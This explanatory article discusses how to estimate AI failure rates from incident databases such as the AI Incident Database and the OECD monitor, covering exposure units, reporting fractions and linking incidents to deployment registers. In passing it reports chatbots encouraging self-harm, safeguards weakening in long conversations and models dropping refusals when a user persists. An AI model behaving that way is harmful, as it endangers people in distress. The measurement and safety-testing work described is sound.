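# Estimating how often AI systems fail when nobody knows how much they are used

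## Why incident counts do not show how often AI fails

An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or came close to causing it. Volunteers or software gather most of the cases from news reports, and engineers, researchers and officials search them to learn what has gone wrong before. The idea comes from aviation, where investigators have kept shared records of accidents and near misses for decades. Aviation analysts know how many miles passengers fly, so they can turn a list of accidents into a rate. For most AI systems, the public has no comparable measure of use, so a list of incidents cannot show how often the systems fail.

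### Two databases and how they collect cases

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, and a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. Anyone may submit a link to a report, which human editors then check. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes how they file all reports of one event under a single incident number. They accept any "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system. By mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached 1828.

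A small number of people submit most incident reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors pass on incidents they read about in articles rather than searching systematically. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), the seven most active submitters had reported more than 70% of all incidents in the database. If one of them stopped submitting, the count would fall even if AI systems failed just as often.

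The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses software to compile its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) from news articles, as described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news-monitoring platform, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups with AI-related tags into incidents (where harm occurred), hazards (where harm could plausibly follow) and unrelated events. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar existing entries and merges it with any that match. The OECD introduced this procedure in November 2024 and is still relabelling older entries, so a trend that spans that date may mix two methods. In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935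 incidents and hazards.

When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two collections earlier in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and AIM held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards. Both draw on news reports, and their sources probably overlap a good deal. Since they cover roughly the same events, the sixfold difference between their incident counts is due more to differences in counting methods than to AI.

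### What one entry stands for

Part of the difference comes from duplicates. AIM adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles will probably become separate events. Coverage of a serious case can continue for years, through lawsuits, settlements and anniversaries. Other entries are what Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives, which are stories about a pattern, a warning or a trend rather than a single event. AIM's entries for November 2026 include a survey about workers whose employers replaced them with AI and later asked them back, which the software labelled an incident, and a forecast of job losses in Germany over 15 years, which it labelled a hazard.

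Duplicates and composite narratives can greatly inflate a count. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for cases in the United States in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, almost a tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and composite narratives, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

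Analysts can clean the data, but they have to choose which kind of error to risk. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged both databases with a third, the AIAAIC repository, and dropped AIM events in which no harm had occurred. This left 9,001 distinct incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, of which 6,129 came from AIM alone. They instructed the language model that did the merging to keep records separate when in doubt, because a wrong merge would erase an incident, whereas a missed one would leave a duplicate. Their total therefore probably overcounts the events in the three collections.

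One entry can also cover many harms. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm wrongly accused families of fraud. The database counts the whole scandal as one incident, although it could have counted each family's case separately. In the self-harm search, Mengesha and colleagues found twelve matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025 and estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Two composite entries accounted for nearly all of those conversations.

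### Three quantities behind one count

Suppose an analyst has dealt with all this and holds a clean list in which each entry is one failure. The length of the list still depends on three things:

expected reports = reporting fraction × failure rate × exposure

Exposure is the number of opportunities for a failure to occur, such as miles driven, conversations held or decisions made. The failure rate is failures divided by exposure. The reporting fraction is the share of failures that end up in the data. Multiplying the three gives the expected number of reports. The actual number varies by chance, so if 50 reports are expected each year, there may be 43 one year and 58 the next.

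A hypothetical translation service has 10 million uses in its first year. It makes a harmful error once in every 10,000 uses, and one error in twenty reaches a database, so there are 1,000 errors and 50 reports. In the second year the database receives 100 reports. Each of the last four rows below describes conditions that would produce that number.

| | Uses | Failures per 10,000 uses | Failures | Reporting fraction | Reports |
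|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 1 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Second year: more use | 20 million | 1 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Second year: more reporting | 10 million | 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year: worse system | 10 million | 2 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Second year: better system, far more use | 40 million | 0.5 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |

In the last row the service has become twice as reliable, and a reader of the raw count would probably conclude the opposite.

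The rate of new entries in the AI Incident Database has recently come close to such a doubling. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed incident numbers 1153 to 1253 for August to October 2025, about 34 new entries a month. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, put the last number for July 2026 at 1618, so the database added 210 numbers between then and mid-November, about 60 a month. People may have used AI more, journalists and volunteers may have looked harder, systems may have become more dangerous, or all of these may have happened at once. Some of the entries may also concern older events, since Atherton noted that part of the 2025 batch had surfaced late.

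Dividing both sides of the relation by exposure shows what a usage figure would add:

reports ÷ exposure = reporting fraction × failure rate

If the translation company truthfully announces 20 million uses in the second year, there are five reports per million uses in both years. This could mean that the failure rate stayed the same, or that it doubled while journalists lost interest and the fraction of failures reported fell from 5% to 2.5%. Even a perfect usage figure gives only the rate of reported failures. Dividing reports by the reporting fraction gives the total number of failures, but calculating the failure rate also requires the number of uses.

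Estimating a failure rate requires both exposure and the reporting fraction, and different methods fill these two gaps. Deployment registers, which list AI systems in use, help to estimate exposure, as do usage disclosures by developers and proxies such as sales or web traffic. Capture-recapture helps only with the reporting fraction. It uses the overlap between incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are missing from all of them.

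If the fraction of failures that get reported stays constant, reported failures per use can still show the trend in real failures per use, though not the absolute rate, because the fraction cancels when the analyst compares two periods. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that trends are more reliable than absolute figures. One of the few available checks gives little support for the assumption that the fraction stays constant. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires companies to file. The monthly figures were barely correlated (0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match), and allowing for delays of up to six months did not help much. However, the database held at most four such incidents in any month, and with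 numbers that small, chance alone would weaken the correlation even if the fraction were constant.

### The "denominator problem"

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (April 2026), Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, treats the count of harms as a numerator and the number of opportunities for harm as the missing denominator. If reported harms double in a year, he argues, systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled, and each explanation calls for a different policy. He regards autonomous vehicles as the one field that largely avoids this problem, because regulators can see the mileage. Knowing that a technology is widespread does little to supply the denominator. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions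 AI shapes, which is the number needed to calculate a rate of discrimination.

Incident counts can be informative without a usage figure, so Santoro goes a little too far in calling a numerator without a denominator "uninterpretable". Mengesha and colleagues use incident counts as a lower bound on harm, and a single well-documented case can prove that a type of failure is possible. McGregor built the AI Incident Database to answer the question "what can go wrong when someone deploys this system", which does not require a rate. Describing the problem as a missing denominator is also slightly misleading, because two of Santoro's own explanations for a doubled count are better reporting and better detection, and no usage figure would correct for either.

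Others had noticed the gap before it had this name. In 2020 McGregor wrote that researchers would struggle to show how the rate of incidents involving policing was changing, and he cited aviation, where deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970. Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that editors often cannot find out how many people a system harmed or exposed. Mengesha and colleagues credit the AI Incident Database's editors and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) with the point that raw counts mix reporting, deployment and harm per use. Santoro encountered the problem while advising a joint project of the AI Incident Database, MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact. Abraham and colleagues, from the same three organisations, set out the three factors in a paper that appeared in the same month as his essay.

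The OECD divides its incident counts by media coverage. According to AIM's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, and the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks proportions of media coverage across 14 themes. These are reasonable measures of press attention but poor substitutes for measures of how much AI is used. A month with many product launches would generate more AI news and lower the share of incidents, even if every system failed as often as before.

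### How a failure reaches a database

The reporting fraction depends on six filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who will report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

Because the filters act one after another, differences in how often each kind of failure passes them multiply. In a hypothetical case where 90% of one kind of failure passes each filter and 50% of another kind does, 53% of the first kind reaches the database and less than 2% of the second. If the two kinds were equally common, their counts would still differ by a factor of 34. A single reporting fraction for AI as a whole therefore makes little sense.

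Some AI failures are never counted because nobody notices them. Paeth and colleagues give the example of recommendation algorithms, which can affect thousands of people without the effect being visible in any one of them. In other cases, victims know that something went wrong but never learn that AI played a part. Santoro writes that employers do not have to disclose when AI helped screen a candidate, and that most electronic health records do not mark which diagnoses an AI system informed. System logs may also record too little or be destroyed, and Paeth and colleagues conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave facts missing.

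Companies' interests have the most influence on disclosure. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes their silence largely to liability law, because a frank written account of a harm may be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Many companies collect bug reports and user complaints without describing them as incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator and found that the companies had disclosed fewer than 2% of them in those filings. The filings are meant for investors, so the figure does not cover what companies may tell other authorities in confidence.

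A failure that becomes public enters a database only if somebody collects it. The AI Incident Database has advised users to treat its contents as representative of "public incidents" rather than of all known ones, and its first cases came largely from the top three pages of Google searches. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a newer catalogue of AI agent failures, also acknowledges that its largest block of records comes from a single independent research site. Mengesha and colleagues contrast two extreme cases. In one, an American chatbot produces a shocking answer that goes viral, the company issues a public statement, and the event is very likely to enter a database. In the other, a credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English penalises residents of certain postcodes, no journalist takes an interest, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has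 identified the pattern.

The last filter, scope, excludes some failures and includes many incidents that involve no malfunction. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer and the user spots it at once, the system has failed, but there is usually no harm or near harm for an editor to record. On the other hand, Allmendinger and colleagues classed 3,828 of their 9,001 incidents, or 43%, as the work of malicious actors, such as fraudsters using deepfakes, and in many of these the software presumably did what its user asked. Even a database that missed nothing within its scope would need sorting before anyone could use it to count failures.

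## Defining the failure and the unit of use

An analyst who wants a failure rate has to decide what counts as a failure and what counts as one use of the system. These choices can change the result by a factor of a thousand or more, so the analyst should make them before collecting data. For example, nobody can answer the question "How often do chatbots give dangerous medical advice?" as it stands, because it does not specify which chatbots or what makes advice dangerous, and "how often" could mean per person, per conversation or per year.

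### The SORT form

Mengesha and colleagues propose a fixed form, called SORT, for such questions. The letters stand for subject (who or what is at risk), opportunity (what exposes the subject to the harm), risk event (the harm to count) and timeframe. The question reads "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" They took the idea from PICO (patient, intervention, comparison, outcome), a form that doctors use to turn a clinical problem into a question that research can answer.

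The question about medical advice could become:

- **Subject:** conversations between adults in the United States and general-purpose chatbots
- **Opportunity:** the user asks how much of a non-prescription medicine to take
- **Risk event:** the chatbot recommends more than the maximum dose on the label
- **Timeframe:** one calendar year

The subject and the opportunity together define the exposure, and the risk event defines the failure. If there were 2 million conversations about doses in a year and the chatbot recommended too high a dose in 400 of them, the failure rate would be 200 per million such conversations. The question doesn't cover wrong diagnoses or dangerous combinations of medicines. An analyst who cares about those should write more questions rather than broaden this one.

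An analyst can define the risk event at different points between the system's output and an injury, for example by counting excessive recommendations, people who followed them or people who fell ill. Illnesses are much rarer than bad recommendations, much more likely to reach the news, and dependent on what the user does. For their self-harm estimate, Mengesha and colleagues count harmful conversations, whether or not anyone is hurt.

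Whether something counts as a failure can also be a matter of judgement. Clinicians who rated chatbot responses for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Mengesha and colleagues had four people check which database entries fitted a question about chatbots, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.87 on whether the risk event had happened but only 0.51 on whether the subject matched. This is a rough check because there were so few raters, but it suggests that analysts should record how they treat borderline cases.

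A question can be too narrow. If the subject is teenagers and the risk event is a death by suicide that a language model assisted, very few incidents will match in full, but many, such as adult cases and attempts, will match in part. Mengesha and colleagues treat a large surplus of partial matches as a sign that the question needs widening. Their software gives no trend if fewer than three incidents match in either period.

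SORT has no equivalent of the comparison in PICO, so the answer to a SORT question can show whether a harm is becoming more common per use, but not whether people would have fared better without the AI system.

### Candidate units

The main units for counting chatbot use are users, conversations and messages. In 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of distress, counted both by user and by message.

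| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures describe opportunities for harm rather than failures. The shares of users are three to seven times higher than the shares of messages, because one such message is enough to count a user for the week, while the same person's messages about recipes or homework lower the share of messages. Suicidal thoughts and emotional attachment look equally common by user, but not by message. (The two figures for suicidal thoughts differ slightly in scope, since only the share of messages includes implicit signs.)

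A count of users must also state the period it covers. Someone who has a crisis in only one week of the year is counted only in that week, so the share over a whole year is probably higher than the weekly 0.15%. The amount of use per user can also change. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the chatbot more often over time, which could raise the number of failures per user even if the chatbot stayed the same.

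AI agents carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as opening a file or running a command. Suppose an old agent takes 100 actions per task, a new one takes 20, and each ruins one task in a thousand. They are equally reliable per task, but the new agent fails once every 20,000 actions and the old one once every 100,000. The new agent looks five times worse per action only because it takes fewer actions to do each task. Hours of running time are a suitable unit for an agent that operates continuously, such as one that monitors an inbox, where a malicious email can arrive at any moment. Fifty copies running for one hour count as fifty hours of exposure.

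A car can crash on any stretch of road, so analysts usually count miles. Mengesha and colleagues ask about injuries and property damage per million miles on public roads. Miles without a passenger belong in the total, since an empty car can still hit a pedestrian. Trips are a better unit for injuries that happen when passengers get in and out, such as a door opening into a cyclist's path. If a service's average trip doubled in length, its door injuries per mile would halve even though the doors were no safer.

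One person can be the subject of many automated decisions, so the same failure rate per decision can affect different numbers of people. Suppose 100 qualified people each apply for 100 jobs, and hiring software wrongly rejects 1% of their applications. If the errors are independent, each person has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful rejection (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If instead the software always misreads one person's CV, that person receives 100 wrongful rejections and the other 99 people receive none.

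Different errors by the same system can also need different exposures. For software that flags benefit fraud, the exposure for false accusations is the number of honest claims it checks, and the exposure for missed fraud is the number of fraudulent claims it checks. A count of all claims is the wrong exposure for either error.

### Three units for medicine

Santoro regards healthcare as the hardest case and proposes three possible units. The table applies them to an invented hospital in which 20 patients a year come to harm after AI was involved in their care.

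| Unit | What it includes | Number per year | Harms per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | Every prediction, score or flag, whether or not anyone sees it | 400,000 | 0.5 |
| AI-assisted decision | Every recommendation to which a clinician responds | 20,000 | 10 |
| Patient encounter involving AI | Every encounter in which an AI system is active | 10,000 | 20 |

Counting model outputs would capture everything the systems do, but a single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, and nobody can tell from current health records which of them contributed to an injury. Encounters are the easiest unit to estimate from existing data, but counting them gives the same weight to a case where AI played a trivial part as to one where it drove the diagnosis. AI-assisted decisions fall between the two, and hospitals could count them if their records marked them. Santoro adds that even a perfectly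 accurate rate of harm per decision would not show that AI caused the harm, because establishing causation would require a comparison with unassisted care.

The AI-assisted decision seems the best of the three units for studying bad advice, but it omits some missed warnings, a problem Santoro does not discuss. If a sepsis warning system gives a dying patient a low risk score, no alert appears and no clinician responds. The exposure would then exclude the most serious kind of miss, so an analyst studying missed warnings would have to count outputs or encounters.

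Santoro also argues that each unit implies a different view of who is responsible. A rate per output presumably directs attention to the developer, a rate per decision to the clinician and the system together, and a rate per encounter to the hospital.

### How the unit can reverse a ranking

Two hypothetical chatbots each have a million monthly users. People ask chatbot A occasional questions and have long chats with chatbot B.

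| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 1 million |
| Messages per user | 10 | 100 |
| Total messages | 10 million | 100 million |
| Failures | 100 | 300 |
| Failures per million users | **100** | 300 |
| Failures per million messages | 10 | **3** |

A is three times safer per user, and B is more than three times safer per message. Both companies could truthfully advertise the safer product. The two rates are linked:

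failures per user = failures per message × messages per user

B's failure rate per message is 0.3 times A's, but its users send ten times as many messages on average, so its failure rate per user is 0.3 × 10 = 3 times A's. The ranking reverses whenever the difference in messages per user is proportionally larger than the difference in failures per message.

### Choosing the unit

The unit of use should count opportunities for the particular harm, so that doubling the number of units, with nothing else about the use changed, would roughly double the harm. Questions about doses are a suitable unit for wrong doses, because twice as many questions should lead to about twice as many wrong doses. Messages are a poor unit for emotional dependence, which develops in one person over weeks or months and would not double if the same chats were split into twice as many messages.

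| Harm | Suitable unit |
|---|---|
| A chatbot recommends an excessive dose | Conversation about a dose |
| A chatbot encourages self-harm | Conversation in which the user raises self-harm |
| A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot | Month of use by one person |
| An agent deletes the wrong files | Action that can delete files |
| A robotaxi hits a pedestrian | Mile driven |
| A robotaxi door injures a cyclist | Trip |
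| Software wrongly rejects a job applicant | Decision about a qualified applicant |

If chatbots A and B sometimes recommend excessive doses, and the same share of messages on each concerns doses, B is safer because its failure rate per message is lower. If the harm is emotional dependence, the relevant rate is per user, and A is safer. B's designers may also have tried to keep people talking. Each extra harmless message would then lower B's rate per message, although the extra use may be part of the problem.

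Several of these units cover only the uses in which the harm could occur. OpenAI estimates that about one message in 2,000 shows signs of suicidal thoughts, so the rate of harmful replies to these messages would be about 2,000 times lower if it were calculated over all messages. The rate over all messages would also fall whenever people used the chatbot more for programming or homework, even if the risk to people in distress stayed the same. According to Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% of American teenagers have used chatbots for emotional support or advice, while more than half have used them to find information or do schoolwork.

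Narrow exposures are harder to count because someone has to pick out the relevant conversations. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 concerns suicide, and a detector classifies 99% of conversations correctly, whatever their subject. In a million conversations, the detector would find 99 of the 100 relevant ones and wrongly flag 9,999 others. OpenAI describes the same trade-off in its measurements and warns that small changes in method can change its estimates considerably.

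Sometimes no count exists for the right unit, and the analyst has to use a coarser one. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many of the people American state and local police arrest on facial recognition leads are wrongly arrested. They could not find counts of these arrests or of police searches, so they used the share of places where police have the technology, based on a sample in which 54 of 268 cities had it in 2020. This measures how far the technology has spread but not how heavily police use it, since a city that doubles its searches still counts as one city.

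### Heavy users and long conversations

A rate per message or per hour describes everyone's risk only if each message or hour carries the same risk. Chatbot use is very uneven. Teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to OpenAI figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). In a hypothetical group of 100 teenagers, two might use it for three hours a day and the other 98 for 11 minutes. The average would be about 14 minutes, and those two would account for a quarter of the total time.

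They could account for far more than a quarter of the harm if long conversations are riskier. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. For example, the chatbot may refer someone to a suicide hotline at first but respond less safely after many messages. Later in 2025, OpenAI reported that its newest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. It chose those conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the remaining few per cent is not a failure rate for ordinary use.

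Independent tests partly support the link with conversation length. *SafeMT* (2025) tested models that handle both images and text and found that all of them tended to give more harmful responses in dialogues with more turns. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models that refused a harmful request at first did not always keep refusing when a simulated user persisted. The study does not attribute this to length alone, because the user's earlier messages and the model's earlier replies also accumulate. The effect also varies by model. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) gave models misleading information and found that Qwen2.5 became less accurate as conversations went on, while DeepSeek's accuracy did not change and it more often responded that it did not know.

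A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the chance of a harmful reply is one in a million at the first message, two in a million at the second, and so on. The expected number of harmful replies in a conversation of *n* messages is then

(1 + 2 + … + *n*) ÷ 1,000,000 = *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2,000,000

Suppose the chance of a harmful reply is one in a million for the first message in a conversation and rises by one in a million with each later message. A million sets of ten 10-message conversations would then produce an average of 550 harmful replies. A million 100-message conversations would produce 5,050, about nine times as many from the same number of messages. The overall rate per message would therefore rise if people began to have longer conversations, even if the model did not change. An analyst can avoid this by calculating separate rates for short, medium and long conversations.

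People in distress may also talk to a chatbot for longer, in which case long conversations would show more harm even if the safeguards did not weaken as conversations went on. Some harms may not be traceable to any single message. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that some risks become clear only over time, from signals spread across several messages, which is a reason to count conversations or users rather than messages.

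### Breaking exposure down by group

An overall rate can fall while every group of users faces a rising one. In this invented example, a chatbot becomes more dangerous for both adults and teenagers:

| | Conversations, year 1 | Failures per million, year 1 | Conversations, year 2 | Failures per million, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 50 million | 5 | 200 million | 6 |
| Teenagers | 10 million | 20 | 10 million | 25 |
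| All users | 60 million | 7.5 | 210 million | 6.9 |

The overall rate falls because adults, who have the lower rate, make up a larger share of use in the second year. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their self-harm estimate could mask such differences because it doesn't separate conversations by the user's age. Most of the widely reported suicides in which a chatbot allegedly played a part involved teenagers. The researchers suggest separate analyses of teenagers and of services such as Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. Character.AI has far fewer users than ChatGPT but is popular with young people.

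In medicine, Santoro wants exposure broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. He argues that a single total would be a form of algorithmic bias, because it would hide the fact that a system works well for most patients and badly for some. The setting can matter as much as the person, since the same model may be harmless in a marketing department and dangerous in a clinic.

Breaking a failure rate down by group works only if failures and exposure are divided into the same groups. News reports usually give a victim's real age, whereas a company often has to infer it. OpenAI applies a teenage version of ChatGPT to accounts it identifies as under 18, according to its *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, yet the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*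 (2026) found that nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or AI companion. Some of these children probably appear in company figures as older users or under a parent's account. If so, dividing reported harm to children by the company's count of young users would overstate the rate.

Failure counts and exposure data can also cover different settings. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) breaks down use by inferred age, gender and place, but covers only consumer plans. An incident involving a school's own ChatGPT subscription would be counted as a failure, but the school's messages would be missing from the exposure data.

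Each extra division also leaves fewer failures in each group. Ten failures spread over five age groups and two settings average one per combination, which is too few to show a trend. So it makes sense to divide exposure only where there is some reason to expect the risk to differ.

### Why deliberate misuse is harder

Somebody can in principle record miles and conversations whether or not anything goes wrong. For fraud or hacking, the equivalent exposure is the number of attempts, including those that failed and those that nobody noticed. This is hard to count because attackers do not declare their attempts and victims rarely report failed ones. The unit is also unclear. For deepfakes, the possible units Santoro lists are the number of fake files produced, the number of people who see them and the number of situations in which one could do harm.

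Dividing successful attacks by reported attacks gives a misleading failure rate. Mengesha and colleagues looked at security incidents at large financial firms in two of the telecoms company Verizon's annual reports. About 87% of the incidents in one year and 96% in the next were confirmed data breaches. These percentages are probably so high because firms deal with failed attacks internally and call in outside investigators mainly after a breach. Most failed attacks would then be missing from Verizon's data, so the figures don't show that almost every attack succeeds.

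AI developers can count only the attempts they detect. Anthropic identified 793 malicious actors using its models between March 2025 and February 2026, a count that excludes those it missed. The number of attempts also depends on the defences, unlike the number of miles a car drives. If a safeguard becomes easier to defeat, more criminals may try, and one person with a script can make thousands of attempts in an hour. Many clumsy automated attempts could lower the share that succeed while the number of victims rises.

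One alternative is to divide by the number of potential targets. About 249 million American adults use the internet and could come across a deepfake investment scam, but that number has barely changed since 2023, so dividing by it gives almost the same trend as the raw count of victims. Mengesha and colleagues would prefer even a crude estimate of how many people criminals actually target, because only that number would help show whether the scams are becoming more effective or just more common.

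## Linking incidents to registers of deployed AI systems

Even when nobody outside a company can count how often people use its AI systems, an analyst may be able to count the systems themselves. Several governments have set up registers of deployed systems or plan to do so. If an analyst could match each incident to a register entry, they could divide the number of failures by the number of systems in service.

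So far, registers and incident databases have developed separately. Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, pointed out that public lists of AI systems had no links to records of what later went wrong, and proposed a database to join the two. They mainly wanted closer monitoring of systems and a clearer timeline of each failure. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, wanted governments to combine incident reports with data on which products contain an AI model and how much people use those products. Neither pair of records would produce a failure rate by itself, but the rate is simple to calculate once the records are linked.

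### From a match to a rate

The easiest link is a shared identifier. The register gives each system a number, and anyone who reports an incident quotes it. American medical devices already have such numbers. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database that lists each device's unique identifier, name, model and version. Turri and Dzombak compared the fields of three AI incident collections in 2022 and found that none had a field for a register number or a software version, though the AI Incident Database had one for the developer.

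Without an identifier, the analyst has to compare the developer, product, version and user named in the two records. Statisticians call this record linkage. Exact agreement is too strict a test, because a newspaper may use a product's old name or mention only the parent company. The standard method, which Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out in 1969, gives more weight to details that rarely agree by accident. For each detail that agrees, the analyst multiplies the odds of a match by

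share of true pairs that agree ÷ share of false pairs that agree

Suppose a register has 1,000 entries and one of them is the system in a news report. Before any comparison, the odds that a given entry is the right one are 1 to 999. If product names agree in 90% of true pairs and 1% of false ones, agreement on the name multiplies the odds by 90. If towns agree in 80% of true pairs and 4% of false ones, agreement on the town multiplies them by 20. An entry that agrees on both has odds of 1,800 to 999, or a 64% chance of being the right one. Suppose versions agree in 60% of true pairs and 20% of false ones. The chance then rises to 84% if the version also agrees and drops to 47% if it differs. (This treats the details as independent. If one product is especially popular in one town, the true chance is lower.)

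The analyst then has to choose how likely a match must be before it counts. A low threshold attaches failures to the wrong systems, and a high one leaves real failures unmatched, which makes every system look safer.

The last ingredient is a start and end date for each deployment. One system in service for a year is one system-year, and so are two systems in service for six months each. In this invented example, five employers use one of two products, P and Q, to screen job applicants:

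| Employer | Product | In service | System-years | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | January to December | 1.00 | 2 |
| 2 | P | January to December | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | P | July to December | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | Q | January to March | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | Q | April to December | 0.75 | 1 |

Product P has 3 failures in 2.5 system-years, or 1.2 per system-year, and Q has 1 failure in 1 system-year. If the analyst had ignored the dates and divided by the number of employers, the rates would have been 1 failure per system for P and 0.5 for Q, and P would have looked twice as bad as Q. A failure belongs to the period in which it happened, even if a journalist uncovers it after the employer has dropped the product.

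As with any other measure of exposure, the result is a rate of reported failures only.

### Four registers

The registers below differ in what one entry covers, so a system-year from one is not comparable with a system-year from another.

| Register | What one entry covers | Size | Measure of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database of high-risk systems | A product, or one public body's use of it | Not yet open | None |
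| US federal inventory | One use of AI by one agency | 3,611 for 2025 | Estimated licences or users, for common commercial products only |
| UK algorithmic transparency records | One tool in a public body | 33 in January 2025, more since | A written answer about frequency and scale |
| FDA list of AI-enabled devices | One authorised device | More than 1,200 in mid-2025 | None |

The EU's AI Act provides for a central database of "high-risk" systems, including many of those for schools, police forces and the management of workers. *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (Henning, 2026) reports that the European Commission will not open the database until the second half of 2027. Linking incidents to its entries would be fairly easy, because companies must submit the details listed in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*. These include the developer, the trade name, any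 other reference needed to trace the system, and the countries where it is available. A public body that uses a system must also give the web address of the developer's entry, which ties each deployment to a product.

The database has no fields for the version, the start date, or the number of users or decisions. Each entry shows only whether the system is on the market or in service, withdrawn, or recalled, so an analyst would have to save copies of the database regularly to track when a system appeared or its status changed.

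Every year, the US Office of Management and Budget collects a list of AI uses from each federal agency. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the total as 3,611 uses at 56 agencies. Only 1,818 of these were deployed or being piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), and the rest include planned and retired systems. Dividing failures by the full list would therefore give about half the rate that dividing by active systems would.

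OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) separates these individual entries from a consolidated report on widely used commercial AI. The consolidated reports give a rough measure of volume, which most registers lack. OSHRC, a small federal agency that rules on workplace safety disputes, put its use of Microsoft 365 apps for editing images in the band "1-100" licences or users in its *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025). The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* also comes with estimated licence counts. However, a licence that an employee never uses counts as much as one used daily.

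British government departments publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. The template has a field for how often and on what scale staff use the tool, so it comes closest to collecting exposure data. But departments answer in their own words, so one may give decisions per month and another the number of staff. The collection also held only 33 records in early 2025, far too few to cover British government, let alone British companies.

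The FDA's list names the AI-enabled medical devices that the agency has authorised for sale in the United States, but does not show how many hospitals, if any, use each one. Manufacturers, health professionals and patients report harm involving any medical device to a separate FDA database called MAUDE. Linking would probably work best for medical devices, because MAUDE reports name the product and the identifier database holds models and versions. The analyst would still have to read the reports, since a complaint about a scanner with AI software may concern a broken cable. The FDA warns against calculating failure rates from MAUDE because many events go unreported and nobody knows how often people use the devices.

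### Systems missing from the list

Suppose ten systems are in service for a year, each fails once, and only five are in the register. An analyst who divides all ten failures by the five registered system-years gets a rate of 2, twice the true figure. Leaving out the five unmatched failures gives the right answer of 1, but only because the unregistered systems were as reliable as the others. Organisations that keep careful records may also run their systems more carefully, in which case the rate for registered systems would be too low for the rest. (Comparing two incomplete registers can help to estimate how many systems are in neither.)

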